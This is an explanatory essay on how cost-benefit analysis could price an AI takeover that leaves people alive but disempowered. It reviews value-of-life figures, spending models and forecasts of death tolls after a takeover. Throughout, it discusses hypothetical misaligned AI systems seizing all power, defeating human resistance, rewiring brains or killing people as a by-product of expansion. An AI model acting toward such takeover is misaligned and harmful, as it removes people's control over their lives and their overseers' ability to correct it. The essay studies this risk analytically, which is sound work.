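# The cost to living people of an AI takeover that kills no one

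## What people would lose, and how cost-benefit analysis prices harm

In an AI takeover, AI systems that humans do not control hold effectively all power over the world. Most writing about the danger has focused on human extinction. A takeover could also leave people alive but permanently without a say in their government, and perhaps in how they live, which philosophers call disempowerment. Putting a money value on this loss matters because governments decide how much to spend against a danger partly by cost-benefit analysis, in which they estimate the money value of the harm a measure would prevent and compare it with the measure's cost. Economists and philosophers who apply this method to AI and count only people now alive usually measure the harm in deaths, and there is no comparable standard value for what survivors would lose.

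Suppose that AI systems come to run every army, court, bank and power station permanently. Nobody dies. Everyone has enough to eat, a decent home and a doctor, and daily life goes on much as before. But no vote, strike or revolt can ever change anything the systems decide. Most people would say that a 40-year-old who lives through the change has lost something, and some would add that he or she may have gained something too. It is hard to measure these losses and gains in units that an official weighing a safety budget could use.

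### Autonomy, welfare and political power

Three things are at stake for that 40-year-old. Personal autonomy is control over one's own life, including where to live, what work to do, whom to marry and what to say. Welfare covers material conditions, such as income and health, and also how life feels. Political power is a share in deciding how one's country, and humanity as a whole, is run. These can vary independently. A long-settled foreigner who can't vote may have as much autonomy and comfort as citizens do. A prisoner in a clean, warm jail has lost most autonomy but still has enough to eat. In the imagined case, people have lost all political power but kept their material welfare. The description doesn't settle how much autonomy they have, since rulers who answer to nobody might leave people alone or closely control their daily lives. How life feels would depend on that too, and on how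 much people mind their situation.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three possibilities by the kind of power involved. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach who sets the team's training with the players' consent and for their good has power over them but does not dominate them. AI systems would plausibly dominate people if they could overrule them at will and were under no pressure to heed their interests. On a view that goes back to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, this would be true even if the systems never gave an order. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, including the capacity to get food and shelter, form friendships and find some meaning. Disenfranchisement is the human species' loss of influence over the direction of civilisation, which would rule out control by a single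 human dictator as well as democracy.

Incapacitation therefore involves losing both autonomy and welfare, and disenfranchisement is the loss of political power on the largest scale. Domination is harder to classify, because unused power over people changes neither their daily lives nor their income. Bales also describes a case in which the kinds do not occur together: humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. People could live well and govern themselves on Earth, yet have no say in nearly everything that civilisation did. Someone who cares mainly about their own life might pay very little to avoid that, but a great deal to avoid incapacitation.

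How far disempowerment would go depends on the AI systems' goals and strength. Systems with modest, short-range goals would have little use for most resources or for control of society. Systems with long-term, large-scale goals could benefit from every extra resource and might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Weak systems could not rule, and overwhelmingly strong ones would need neither human labour nor protection from revolt, so they might not bother to control people, though they might still take the land and energy that people live on. Bales calls the range in between a Goldilocks zone, where systems can overpower people and still have a reason to. Even there, trade might serve them better than force. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment speculative and mostly sets aside how bad each kind would be, so the paper provides categories for a cost-benefit analysis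 but no numbers for pricing them.

### Losing control by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose these things more slowly, without a coup or any AI system plotting against them. It argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people, to the extent that they do, partly because people openly press them to by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because governments and companies need people. Payments for labour make up about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 percent, so firms depend on people both to make things and to buy them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

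AI that does the same work better and more cheaply removes the need for human workers. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind firms that do not. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, the state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits, and machines take over much of the policing and soldiering. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with rentier states, whose governments get more of their income from oil or similar sources than from taxes and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue but decide little, because politicians would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. Redistribution could keep incomes up, but citizens who depend on state payments would lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state would gain leverage over them.

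Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks toward zero. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI activity raises the price of land, energy and materials beyond what they can afford. The takeover imagined here fits the relative form, but Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could end in extinction, so a takeover that kills no one at first may still kill people later.

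The strength of this argument depends on whether institutions respond to people because they need them. The rentier comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because oil governments still employ human soldiers and clerks, and no state has yet stopped needing people entirely. Constitutions and property rights might also last longer than the argument assumes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that no such safeguard is independent, because companies can use their money to change laws and states can use their control of information to change what citizens will defend. A gradual takeover would also make the loss harder to price, since rising incomes could hide the decline in power and people might never have a clear chance to refuse it.

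### The value of a statistical life

Officials who price deaths use the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. If the risk remains, one of them will die on average, though nobody knows who. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million to prevent that one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million.

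Current US figures are somewhat higher. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, in 2025 dollars, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). It takes a 2013 midpoint of $9.0 million from a review of studies and adjusts it for inflation and real income growth. The Department of Transportation uses almost the same value, $14.2 million for a base year of 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The Environmental Protection Agency recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update for each analysis.

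The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. Economists infer it from choices such as buying smoke detectors and car safety features, or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* warns that it is not what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. Many people would give everything they had to save themselves, but few could raise $14 million. EPA says the risks its rules reduce range up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. Published probabilities of AI catastrophe are often far larger, so applying the VSL to them extrapolates well beyond the choices it was inferred from.

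### Paying to keep, and accepting a loss

The calculation with the 10,000 people used willingness to pay, the most that someone would give to keep or gain something. Willingness to accept is the least that someone would take to give it up. The two often differ in surveys and experiments, even for things like a mug or a bus ticket, where they should be close. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found that willingness to accept averaged 3.28 times willingness to pay across all goods, 5.09 times for health and safety, and 6.23 times for environmental goods, as cited in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues, 2020). The gap was wider for public and non-market goods than for ordinary private ones, and the use of hypothetical questions could not explain all of it. Rotteveel and colleagues' own estimates, for health care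 alone, were lower. Individual data from six of their 13 papers gave a ratio of 1.86, or 1.70 after adjustment for age, sex and income, and the result varied considerably depending on how they treated people who had named a price of zero.

Several mechanisms widen the gap, and all of them would apply to a permanent loss of self-government. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. Someone with $500,000 to live on for the rest of their life cannot offer more than that to avert a takeover that was otherwise certain, yet might turn down $50 million to consent to one. People also demand more for a good that money cannot replace, and nobody can buy another self-governing society. Finally, people tend to weigh a loss from their current position more heavily than a gain of the same size. The meta-analyses did not cover anything like the end of human self-rule, so their ratios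 are only a rough guide to the size of the gap in that case. If the pattern for public goods carries over, the gap for disempowerment should be near the upper end of the range or above it.

Which measure applies depends partly on what people are entitled to. A government that asks citizens to fund AI safety through their taxes wants to know what they would pay. If people are entitled to go on governing themselves, a company that proposes to expose them to a risk of takeover should have to ask what compensation they would accept. In either case, an analysis should not mix the two measures. Dividing the compensation people demand for losing self-government by the official VSL, which is based on willingness to pay, would make disempowerment look worse relative to death than people think it is, perhaps several times worse.

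### What a count of deaths leaves out

An analyst who values a takeover by multiplying expected deaths by the value of a statistical life ($14.1 million) would count a takeover that kills no one as costing nothing, however badly it affects the survivors. Definitions can also exclude such a takeover before any calculation. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people as global catastrophes.

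In theory, cost-benefit analysis can count the harm of a takeover that kills no one. EPA defines the benefits of an environmental policy as what individuals would pay for risk reductions "or for other improvements", and economists value clean views and shorter commutes the same way. If people would pay to avoid living under rulers they can never remove, the analysis should include that amount. Agencies already price some harms that kill nobody. Kearsley gives a value of $726,000, at a 3 percent discount rate, for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. By the same method, a chronic illness that took 0.1 off the score in every remaining year of a 40-year-old's life would cost about $1.7 million, or about 12 percent of the value of a statistical life (VSL). But the scores measure health, so a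 healthy person who had lost all political power would still have a high score.

In practice, a harm that nobody has priced tends to drop out of the total. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recounts EPA's announcement in January 2026 that it would stop putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, which are far better documented than disempowerment. The agency cited uncertainty in the estimates. As a result of its choice, those harms had no monetary value in the analysis behind its decision. Executive Order 13563, quoted in the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulatory Impact Analysis: Frequently Asked Questions* (2011), does let agencies consider and discuss values they cannot price, such as "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts". That discussion may sway the person who decides, but it does not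 change the dollar total.

### A formula for the whole loss

Adding deaths and disempowerment together requires two more quantities. The death share, *d*, is the expected fraction of living people who die if a takeover happens. The disempowerment weight, *w*, is a survivor's loss as a fraction of the VSL. A *w* of 0 means survivors lose nothing on balance, 1 means their fate is as bad as death, and above 1 means it is worse. A negative *w* means they gain on balance, as they might if the new rulers cured most diseases and otherwise left people alone.

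In principle, *w* could also be estimated from what the 10,000 people would pay. Suppose each would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death and $200 to remove the same chance of living out their life disempowered. The $200 payments total $2 million, a fifth of their VSL, so *w* is 0.2. That figure would be an average over very different lives, from comfortable neglect to close management. It would also be an average over people with different starting points, since a citizen of a dictatorship, for example, has less political power to lose than a citizen of a democracy.

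If a takeover happens, a person dies with probability *d* and loses the full VSL, or survives with probability 1 − *d* and loses *w* times the VSL. Hence:

**Expected loss per person = VSL × probability of takeover × [*d* + *w*(1 − *d*)]**

With a VSL of $10 million, a 10 percent probability of takeover, a death share of one half and a *w* of 0.2, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the expected loss is $10 million × 0.1 × 0.6 = $600,000 per person. Nobody would actually pay that much. The calculation is more useful for small changes in risk, where the VSL is more reliable. A measure that cut the probability of takeover by one hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $600 to each person.

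An analyst who counted only deaths would put 0.5 in the bracket and value the same measure at $500. One who assumed that every takeover kills everybody would put 1 there and get $1,000. If *w* is between 0 and 1, counting only deaths understates the loss by *w*(1 − *d*), while assuming that everybody dies overstates it by (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*). Both errors grow with the share of people who survive. If *w* is above 1, even assuming that everybody dies understates the loss, and if *w* is below 0, counting only deaths overstates it.

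## How present-generation models of AI risk treat survivors

Present-generation accounting is cost-benefit analysis that counts only the interests of people now alive. Applied to AI, it has produced very different recommendations: spending up to $400 billion on a package of precautions, spending about a sixth of national income every year for a decade, or building superintelligence fairly soon despite the danger. The models behind these recommendations all include a value for dying in a catastrophe but no separate value for living through one, so they omit the disempowerment weight *w*.

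### A catastrophe defined by deaths

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations count for nothing. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one disaster. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population below 9 billion, so each American has at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying if one happens. Each American's risk of dying this way is therefore about 1 percent per decade, roughly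 ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The cost-benefit calculation needs only the change in this risk. Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI, and to cut the ten-year risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. There are no direct data on the size of that cut, so they defend their estimate with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge set of worlds that differ only in what we are unsure about in our own, and ask whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. They think it plausibly would.

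Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that prevents an expected 181,500 deaths. At $7 million per death prevented, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost now and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion.

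These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points a better estimate. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

In the basic calculation, up to four people in nine survive the catastrophe, and nothing that happens to them afterwards affects the total. This is an omission for nuclear war too, since survivors of a nuclear famine would lose a great deal. But a nuclear war on that scale kills so many people that a count of deaths captures much of the harm, whereas an AI takeover might kill very few people, in which case the count would miss almost all of the harm.

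Shulman and Thornley list some benefits that their total leaves out. The package would also prevent disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people and save foreign lives, and death by famine or plague may be worse than death on the road. They do not list survivors' loss of self-government. They also redo the calculation at $100,000 per QALY and get about $412 billion. QALYs can be used to measure reduced quality of life as well as years lost to early death, but Shulman and Thornley count only the years lost. They later propose that agencies count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. This could perhaps include what citizens would pay to preserve human self-rule, but Shulman and Thornley apply the proposal to funding refuges that help civilisation recover.

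### Extinction as the only bad outcome

Shulman and Thornley test one package of measures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out how much a society should ideally spend. The model has a single representative person, who divides an income *y* between consumption, *c*, and spending on safety, *x*. At the end of a first period, about ten years long, AI either causes human extinction or does not. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

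**u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V***

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction that consumption brings now, *V* is the satisfaction from the whole of life after the first period, and β discounts *V* because it comes later. The formula has no term for what the person gets if the catastrophe happens, with probability δ, because the model assumes that the catastrophe kills them and assigns death a value of zero.

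At the best level of spending, one more dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety. Economists call this the first-order condition:

**u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V***

The left side is the value of a little more consumption today. The right side is the fall in extinction risk that a little more spending would buy, multiplied by the value of the life that it protects. Writing *s* for the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges the condition into a product of three numbers:

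***s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of life in years of consumption**

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01 and takes a 1 percent risk of extinction over two decades as a reasonable benchmark. Jones then divides a $10 million value of life by US consumption of about $56,000 per person to get roughly 180. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be worthwhile.

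Unlike that rough product, the full model accounts for how effectiveness, risk and consumption change as spending rises. Its baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones's January 2025 draft and the March version give the same figure. The abstract of the chapter Jones later published ends with the milder claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios.

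Such large shares of GDP come from the high value of life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, while US GDP per person is about $85,000. The result also moves a good deal when Jones changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent | 8.3 |
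| Extinction risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Value of life of $5 million rather than $10 million | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20 percent of the risk, not 50 percent | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk, not 50 percent | 7.2 |
| People also care about a future population as large as today's | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs, optimal spending was zero, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it.

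The economist Judith Chevalier, who discussed the work in *Existential AI risk* (2025), says its main conclusion "seems incontrovertible" but points out that it leaves open who would do the spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending, and that in some cases a representative person would prefer not to develop the technology at all. The weakest inputs are those for how effectively spending reduces risk, because nobody has observed how spending a year's GDP would change the risk of extinction. The case for spending something is therefore much stronger than the case for the figure of 15.8 percent.

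A bad outcome worth exactly zero is reasonable if the outcome is extinction, but it can't describe people who live on under AI rule.

### Launching superintelligence to live longer

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that avoiding a dangerous launch would not make them safe, because without some great medical advance they will all die fairly soon. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

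The simplest version compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It therefore raises life expectancy if:

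**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the centuries of life a successful launch would add. If a launch extended remaining life only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, Bostrom's medium rate, distant centuries count for almost nothing, and the threshold for launching now rather than never is about 44 percent even with a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

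Bostrom then lets safety improve with time, which can make waiting worthwhile. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and research lowers this risk by 5 percent of its current level each year. Without discounting, the best wait is about nine years, when the risk would still be about 32 percent. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Other versions let life after a launch be better as well as longer, or give each extra year less value than the one before, since few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. In many of these versions, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

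In every version, a failed launch ends people's lives. The quality weights apply only to life before the launch and life after a successful one, and Bostrom requires them to be positive, so no outcome in the models is worse than death. The models leave out permanent servitude to AI systems or to the people who control them.

Survivors appear briefly near the end, in a note where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could instead stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The arithmetic stays the same, so a launch that was certain to kill half of humanity would score the same as one with an even chance of killing everybody. But this works only if each survivor of a partial catastrophe gets the same 1,400 years, at the same quality, as people would have after a launch that went well.

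Bostrom writes that, on the paper's assumptions, the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence (systems whose goals conflict with human ones) is "plausibly as high as 100%", because it is far from certain that everyone would die. If such systems were sure to take over and half of humanity died, the survivors would each need to live more than 80 further years, at today's quality of life, for average life expectancy to rise. If they lived another 1,400 years, launching the systems would be a net gain even if those years were only 6 percent as good as life now. If they lived the usual 40 more years, it would be a net loss. With a 3 percent discount rate, even 1,400 years would not be enough unless life was also about 12 percent better than today.

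The remark holds only if AI rulers who do not share human goals still give their subjects medicine that stops ageing. That could happen if treating people took very little of the systems' resources. But Bales's reasons for thinking that very powerful systems might leave people alone do not imply that they would provide health care. Measured in undiscounted years of life, a survivor who gains 1,360 years while a victim loses 40 has a *w* of −34. With discounting at 3 percent, *w* is about −0.8. Neither figure accounts for being ruled.

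Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis covers only the interests of existing people and sets aside future generations, digital minds and other matters that most people would find strange. He also says it does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing and partly because attempts to pause could backfire. They could shift AI work to the military, raise the risk of AI-assisted coups, or create an enforcement system that pushes the world toward totalitarianism. These are losses of political power like those a takeover would bring. Bostrom includes them as possible harms of delay without quantifying them, but he does not list what people might lose politically if superintelligence arrives and lets them live.

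In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this approach counts people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He suggests that an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000, would probably react with disbelief at the question rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He offers no survey to support that guess. The objection still matters for cost-benefit analysis, which counts what someone would pay to keep humans in charge even if a takeover would lengthen that person's life. Bostrom could account for such a preference by lowering the quality weight on life under AI rule, but he would first have to model AI rule as a separate outcome.

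Haggstrom also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never discusses consent. If people had a right to refuse, the relevant measure would be willingness to accept, which is the least compensation they would take to bear the risk. People may not have agreed to a gamble even if a calculation of life expectancy shows that it would benefit them on average.

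### Probabilities of takeover, priced as death

Ord's 10 percent is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, not of the chance that AI kills 5 billion people. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so permanent AI rule over a living population could qualify. Shulman and Thornley separate the two ideas when they discuss nuclear war. They use 5 percent, the figure for full-scale war, instead of Ord's 0.1 percent for a nuclear existential catastrophe, because a war could kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. They say the 3 percent for pandemics should go up for the same reason. For AI they use the existential figure unadjusted, although here the correction could lower it, since an AI system could end humanity's prospects without killing billions. Their own account of how AI might go wrong ends with systems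 that seize control and defeat any human response, and doesn't include the deaths of 5 billion people.

If half of Ord's AI catastrophes killed fewer than 5 billion people, the combined risk over the century would be about 12.5 percent rather than 17 percent. The $646 billion figure would not change, because it comes from an assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of mass death, whatever the starting level. But that cut would be harder to achieve, because AI safety research would have to lower the probability of takeover by 0.2 points to lower the risk of mass death by 0.1.

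Jones models only extinction, although the sources Jones cites also cover outcomes that people could survive. Early on, Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" Russell is asking about control, which people could lose and stay alive. Jones then cites a survey that asked AI researchers about extinction together with "permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, and Jones describes this result as existential risk.

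But Jones's baseline risk is 1 percent, far below the survey's medians. Even if four-fifths of a 5 percent estimate was about disempowerment, 1 percent would remain for extinction, so the baseline may not overcount deaths at all. It more likely errs by leaving out the other 4 percentage points, which might be mostly disempowerment. A second set of simulations could overcount deaths, because Jones draws the risk from a range of 0 to 10 percent, which reaches the survey's numbers, and treats all of it as extinction. Average spending in those simulations rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

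Bostrom's models define the risk as extinction and show results for risks from 1 to 99 percent without adopting an outside estimate, so they are consistent as they stand. But a reader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of "doom", half of it extinction and half permanent disempowerment, has no correct figure to enter. Entering 20 percent counts the disempowered as dead, while entering 10 percent counts them as living for 1,400 years in a world where everything went well.

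Removing survivable outcomes from a probability that includes them corrects the number of deaths but leaves out the survivors' losses. It also distorts the choice between safety measures. For example, a measure might make a takeover bloodless without making it any less likely. If only deaths count, this measure is a complete success, but that conclusion is right only if survivors lose nothing (*w* = 0). If every existential catastrophe counts as universal death, the measure achieves nothing, because people still lose control permanently. That conclusion is right only if the survivors' fate is as bad as death (*w* = 1).

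Jones's equation needs a small change to avoid both errors. Suppose life under AI rule is worth *V*ᴅ to the person living it. Avoiding a takeover that everyone survives then gains *V* − *V*ᴅ instead of *V*, and *w* is that difference divided by *V*. If a share *d* of people would die, the average gain from avoiding the takeover is *V* × [*d* + *w*(1 − *d*)]. The bracket is the same as in the formula for the whole loss, and δ becomes the probability of takeover instead of extinction. The bracket multiplies the risk, so an error in it matters as much as an equal percentage error in the probability. A bracket of one half has the same effect as halving the value of life, which in the table of results lowers optimal spending from 15.8 to 8.3 percent of GDP.

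## Forecasts of how many people would survive a takeover

Nobody can measure the death share, *d*, because no takeover has happened, and no past event is similar enough to estimate it from. The figures are personal judgements, mostly from blog posts and comments by people who think about AI safety. They range from about half of humanity to nearly everyone.

### An estimate of one half

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AI systems take over, about 50 percent of living people will die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25 percent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

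Greenblatt's main worry is industrial growth. AI systems with effectively all power could expand industry until it boiled the oceans or used up the biosphere, and systems that placed no value on people would let them die as a by-product. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach in space. Even a very weak preference for keeping humans alive might therefore be enough to save them. The systems might acquire that preference in training, or spare people as part of a bargain with other powerful beings, such as aliens, who cared about human survival.

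Greenblatt puts the chance that the systems have at least a weak motive to spare people at perhaps 85 percent, and the chance that a weak motive would not suffice at about 20 percent. It might not suffice if the systems were impatient, if competition with rival systems kept them from slowing down, or if they never acted on such a small priority. That gives 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly a 70 percent chance that people are spared. The figure rises a little because some systems might care a good deal about people and others might not want rapid growth. His final estimate is a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. Adding smaller death tolls in other cases brings the expected share of people killed by industrial expansion to about 30 percent.

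The seizure of power could kill people too. Weak systems might need mass killing to win or to stay in power, while strong ones might kill almost nobody and might even want human allies for a while. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the seizure kills 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. He gives an 8 percent chance that AI systems cause many deaths because they want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them, including a 4 percent chance of extinction. Together with the figure for industrial expansion, these extinction chances add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, which adds 26 points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

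Greenblatt counts some people as dead whose bodies are still alive. He would count it as a death if AI systems rewired someone's brain without consent to make them approve of the new rulers, provided the person would have thought this as bad as dying or became someone very different. He would also count people as dead if their brains were scanned and run as software, unless they would accept this on reflection. These extreme losses of autonomy would otherwise belong in the formula's disempowerment weight, *w*, with a value of about 1 or more. An analyst who uses Greenblatt's 50 percent has to leave them out of *w* to avoid counting them twice.

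This estimate also counts some grim outcomes as survival. AI systems with only a weak motive to spare people might keep them in a shelter while the oceans boiled, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, or run them as software, which would take fewer still. The argument that sparing people takes few resources therefore best supports the barest kinds of survival. Greenblatt's definition of takeover also excludes cases where AI systems gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, so his figure may be too high for a gradual loss of control through the economy.

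### Arguments for a higher death share

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives the basic reasoning. An AI system indifferent to people would use the energy stored in living things, and if it enclosed or dismantled the sun to get more, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence that could threaten the first, and killing them would be easier than policing them forever. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and which remain only because some humans like having them around.

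Soares acknowledges that this reasoning applies only to systems that do not care about people at all. His conclusion that nearly everyone would die also depends on the claim that making an AI system care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also thinks a system might care about something resembling humans and build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival.

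Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, replied under the post that Soares should estimate how many resources an AI system would give up by sparing humanity. Christiano's own estimate was that killing humanity would gain the system between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of what humanity has is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on preserving nature or on respecting gods that they doubt exist. Christiano argued that even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh such a small gain. He thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was war between AI systems, because a few days' delay in a war can decide who wins. Soares did not expect long fights over resources.

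Soares did not dispute Christiano's figures for the cost, so they disagree mostly about motives. Nobody has tested whether an AI system powerful enough to rule and willing to defy its makers would still care slightly about them. But for the death share to be close to 1, such concern would have to be absent or useless in nearly every case, which is hard to be confident about before such systems exist.

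*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's published probability of doom as above 95 percent. This is his probability that a disaster happens, though people sometimes mistake it for the share of people who would die in one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also notes that people use "doom" for permanent disempowerment as well as for extinction.

A reply to Greenblatt accepts some of his approach but expects either few deaths or extinction. It argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, and would either stop the AI system early or provoke it into exterminating them. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. The reply compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill no one, while about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board. It gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive, or only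 a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. It gives an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die and a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent do. From these figures it calculates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation.

That last figure depends on which outcomes count as takeovers. Suppose that half of humanity dies, on average, in the 8 percent of cases between the extremes. Expected deaths are then 29 + 4 = 33 percent of humanity. Dividing that by the 37 percent chance that more than 1 percent of people die gives 89 percent. The reply's figure therefore appears to rest on the assumption that no takeover happens in the other 63 percent of cases. If takeovers that killed almost nobody made up 10 of those 63 percentage points, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would be 33/47, or 70 percent. If they made up 30 points, it would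 be 49 percent, almost the same as Greenblatt's figure.

The formula for expected loss needs only the average death share if *w* is the same however many people die, but *w* probably varies with the death toll. Survivors of a takeover that killed a third of humanity would have lost relatives, cities and medical care as well as self-government. If the reply is right that death tolls would be near zero or near total, almost all survivors would have lived through a takeover with few deaths, so *w* should describe their situation.

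### Christiano's forecasts in 2023 and 2026

In *I'm often asked* (April 2023), Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 22 percent and the probability that most people die because of one at 11 percent, which implies about a 50 percent chance that most people die if a takeover happens. He added in a comment that his probability of most people dying was close to the fraction of people he expected to be killed, so his figures also suggest a *d* of about 0.5. He warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Someone who replied with a similar list guessed that in about half of takeovers, many people would end up living "pretty reasonable lives".

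Christiano also gave a 9 percent chance that most people die for reasons other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war, around the time that powerful AI arrives. If all of that probability falls in the 78 percent of futures without a takeover, people in those futures face roughly a 12 percent chance of mass death. Preventing a takeover would lower the expected share of people who die by 38 points, from 50 percent to 12 percent. Using the full 50 points assumes that everyone saved from a takeover is safe from the other disasters.

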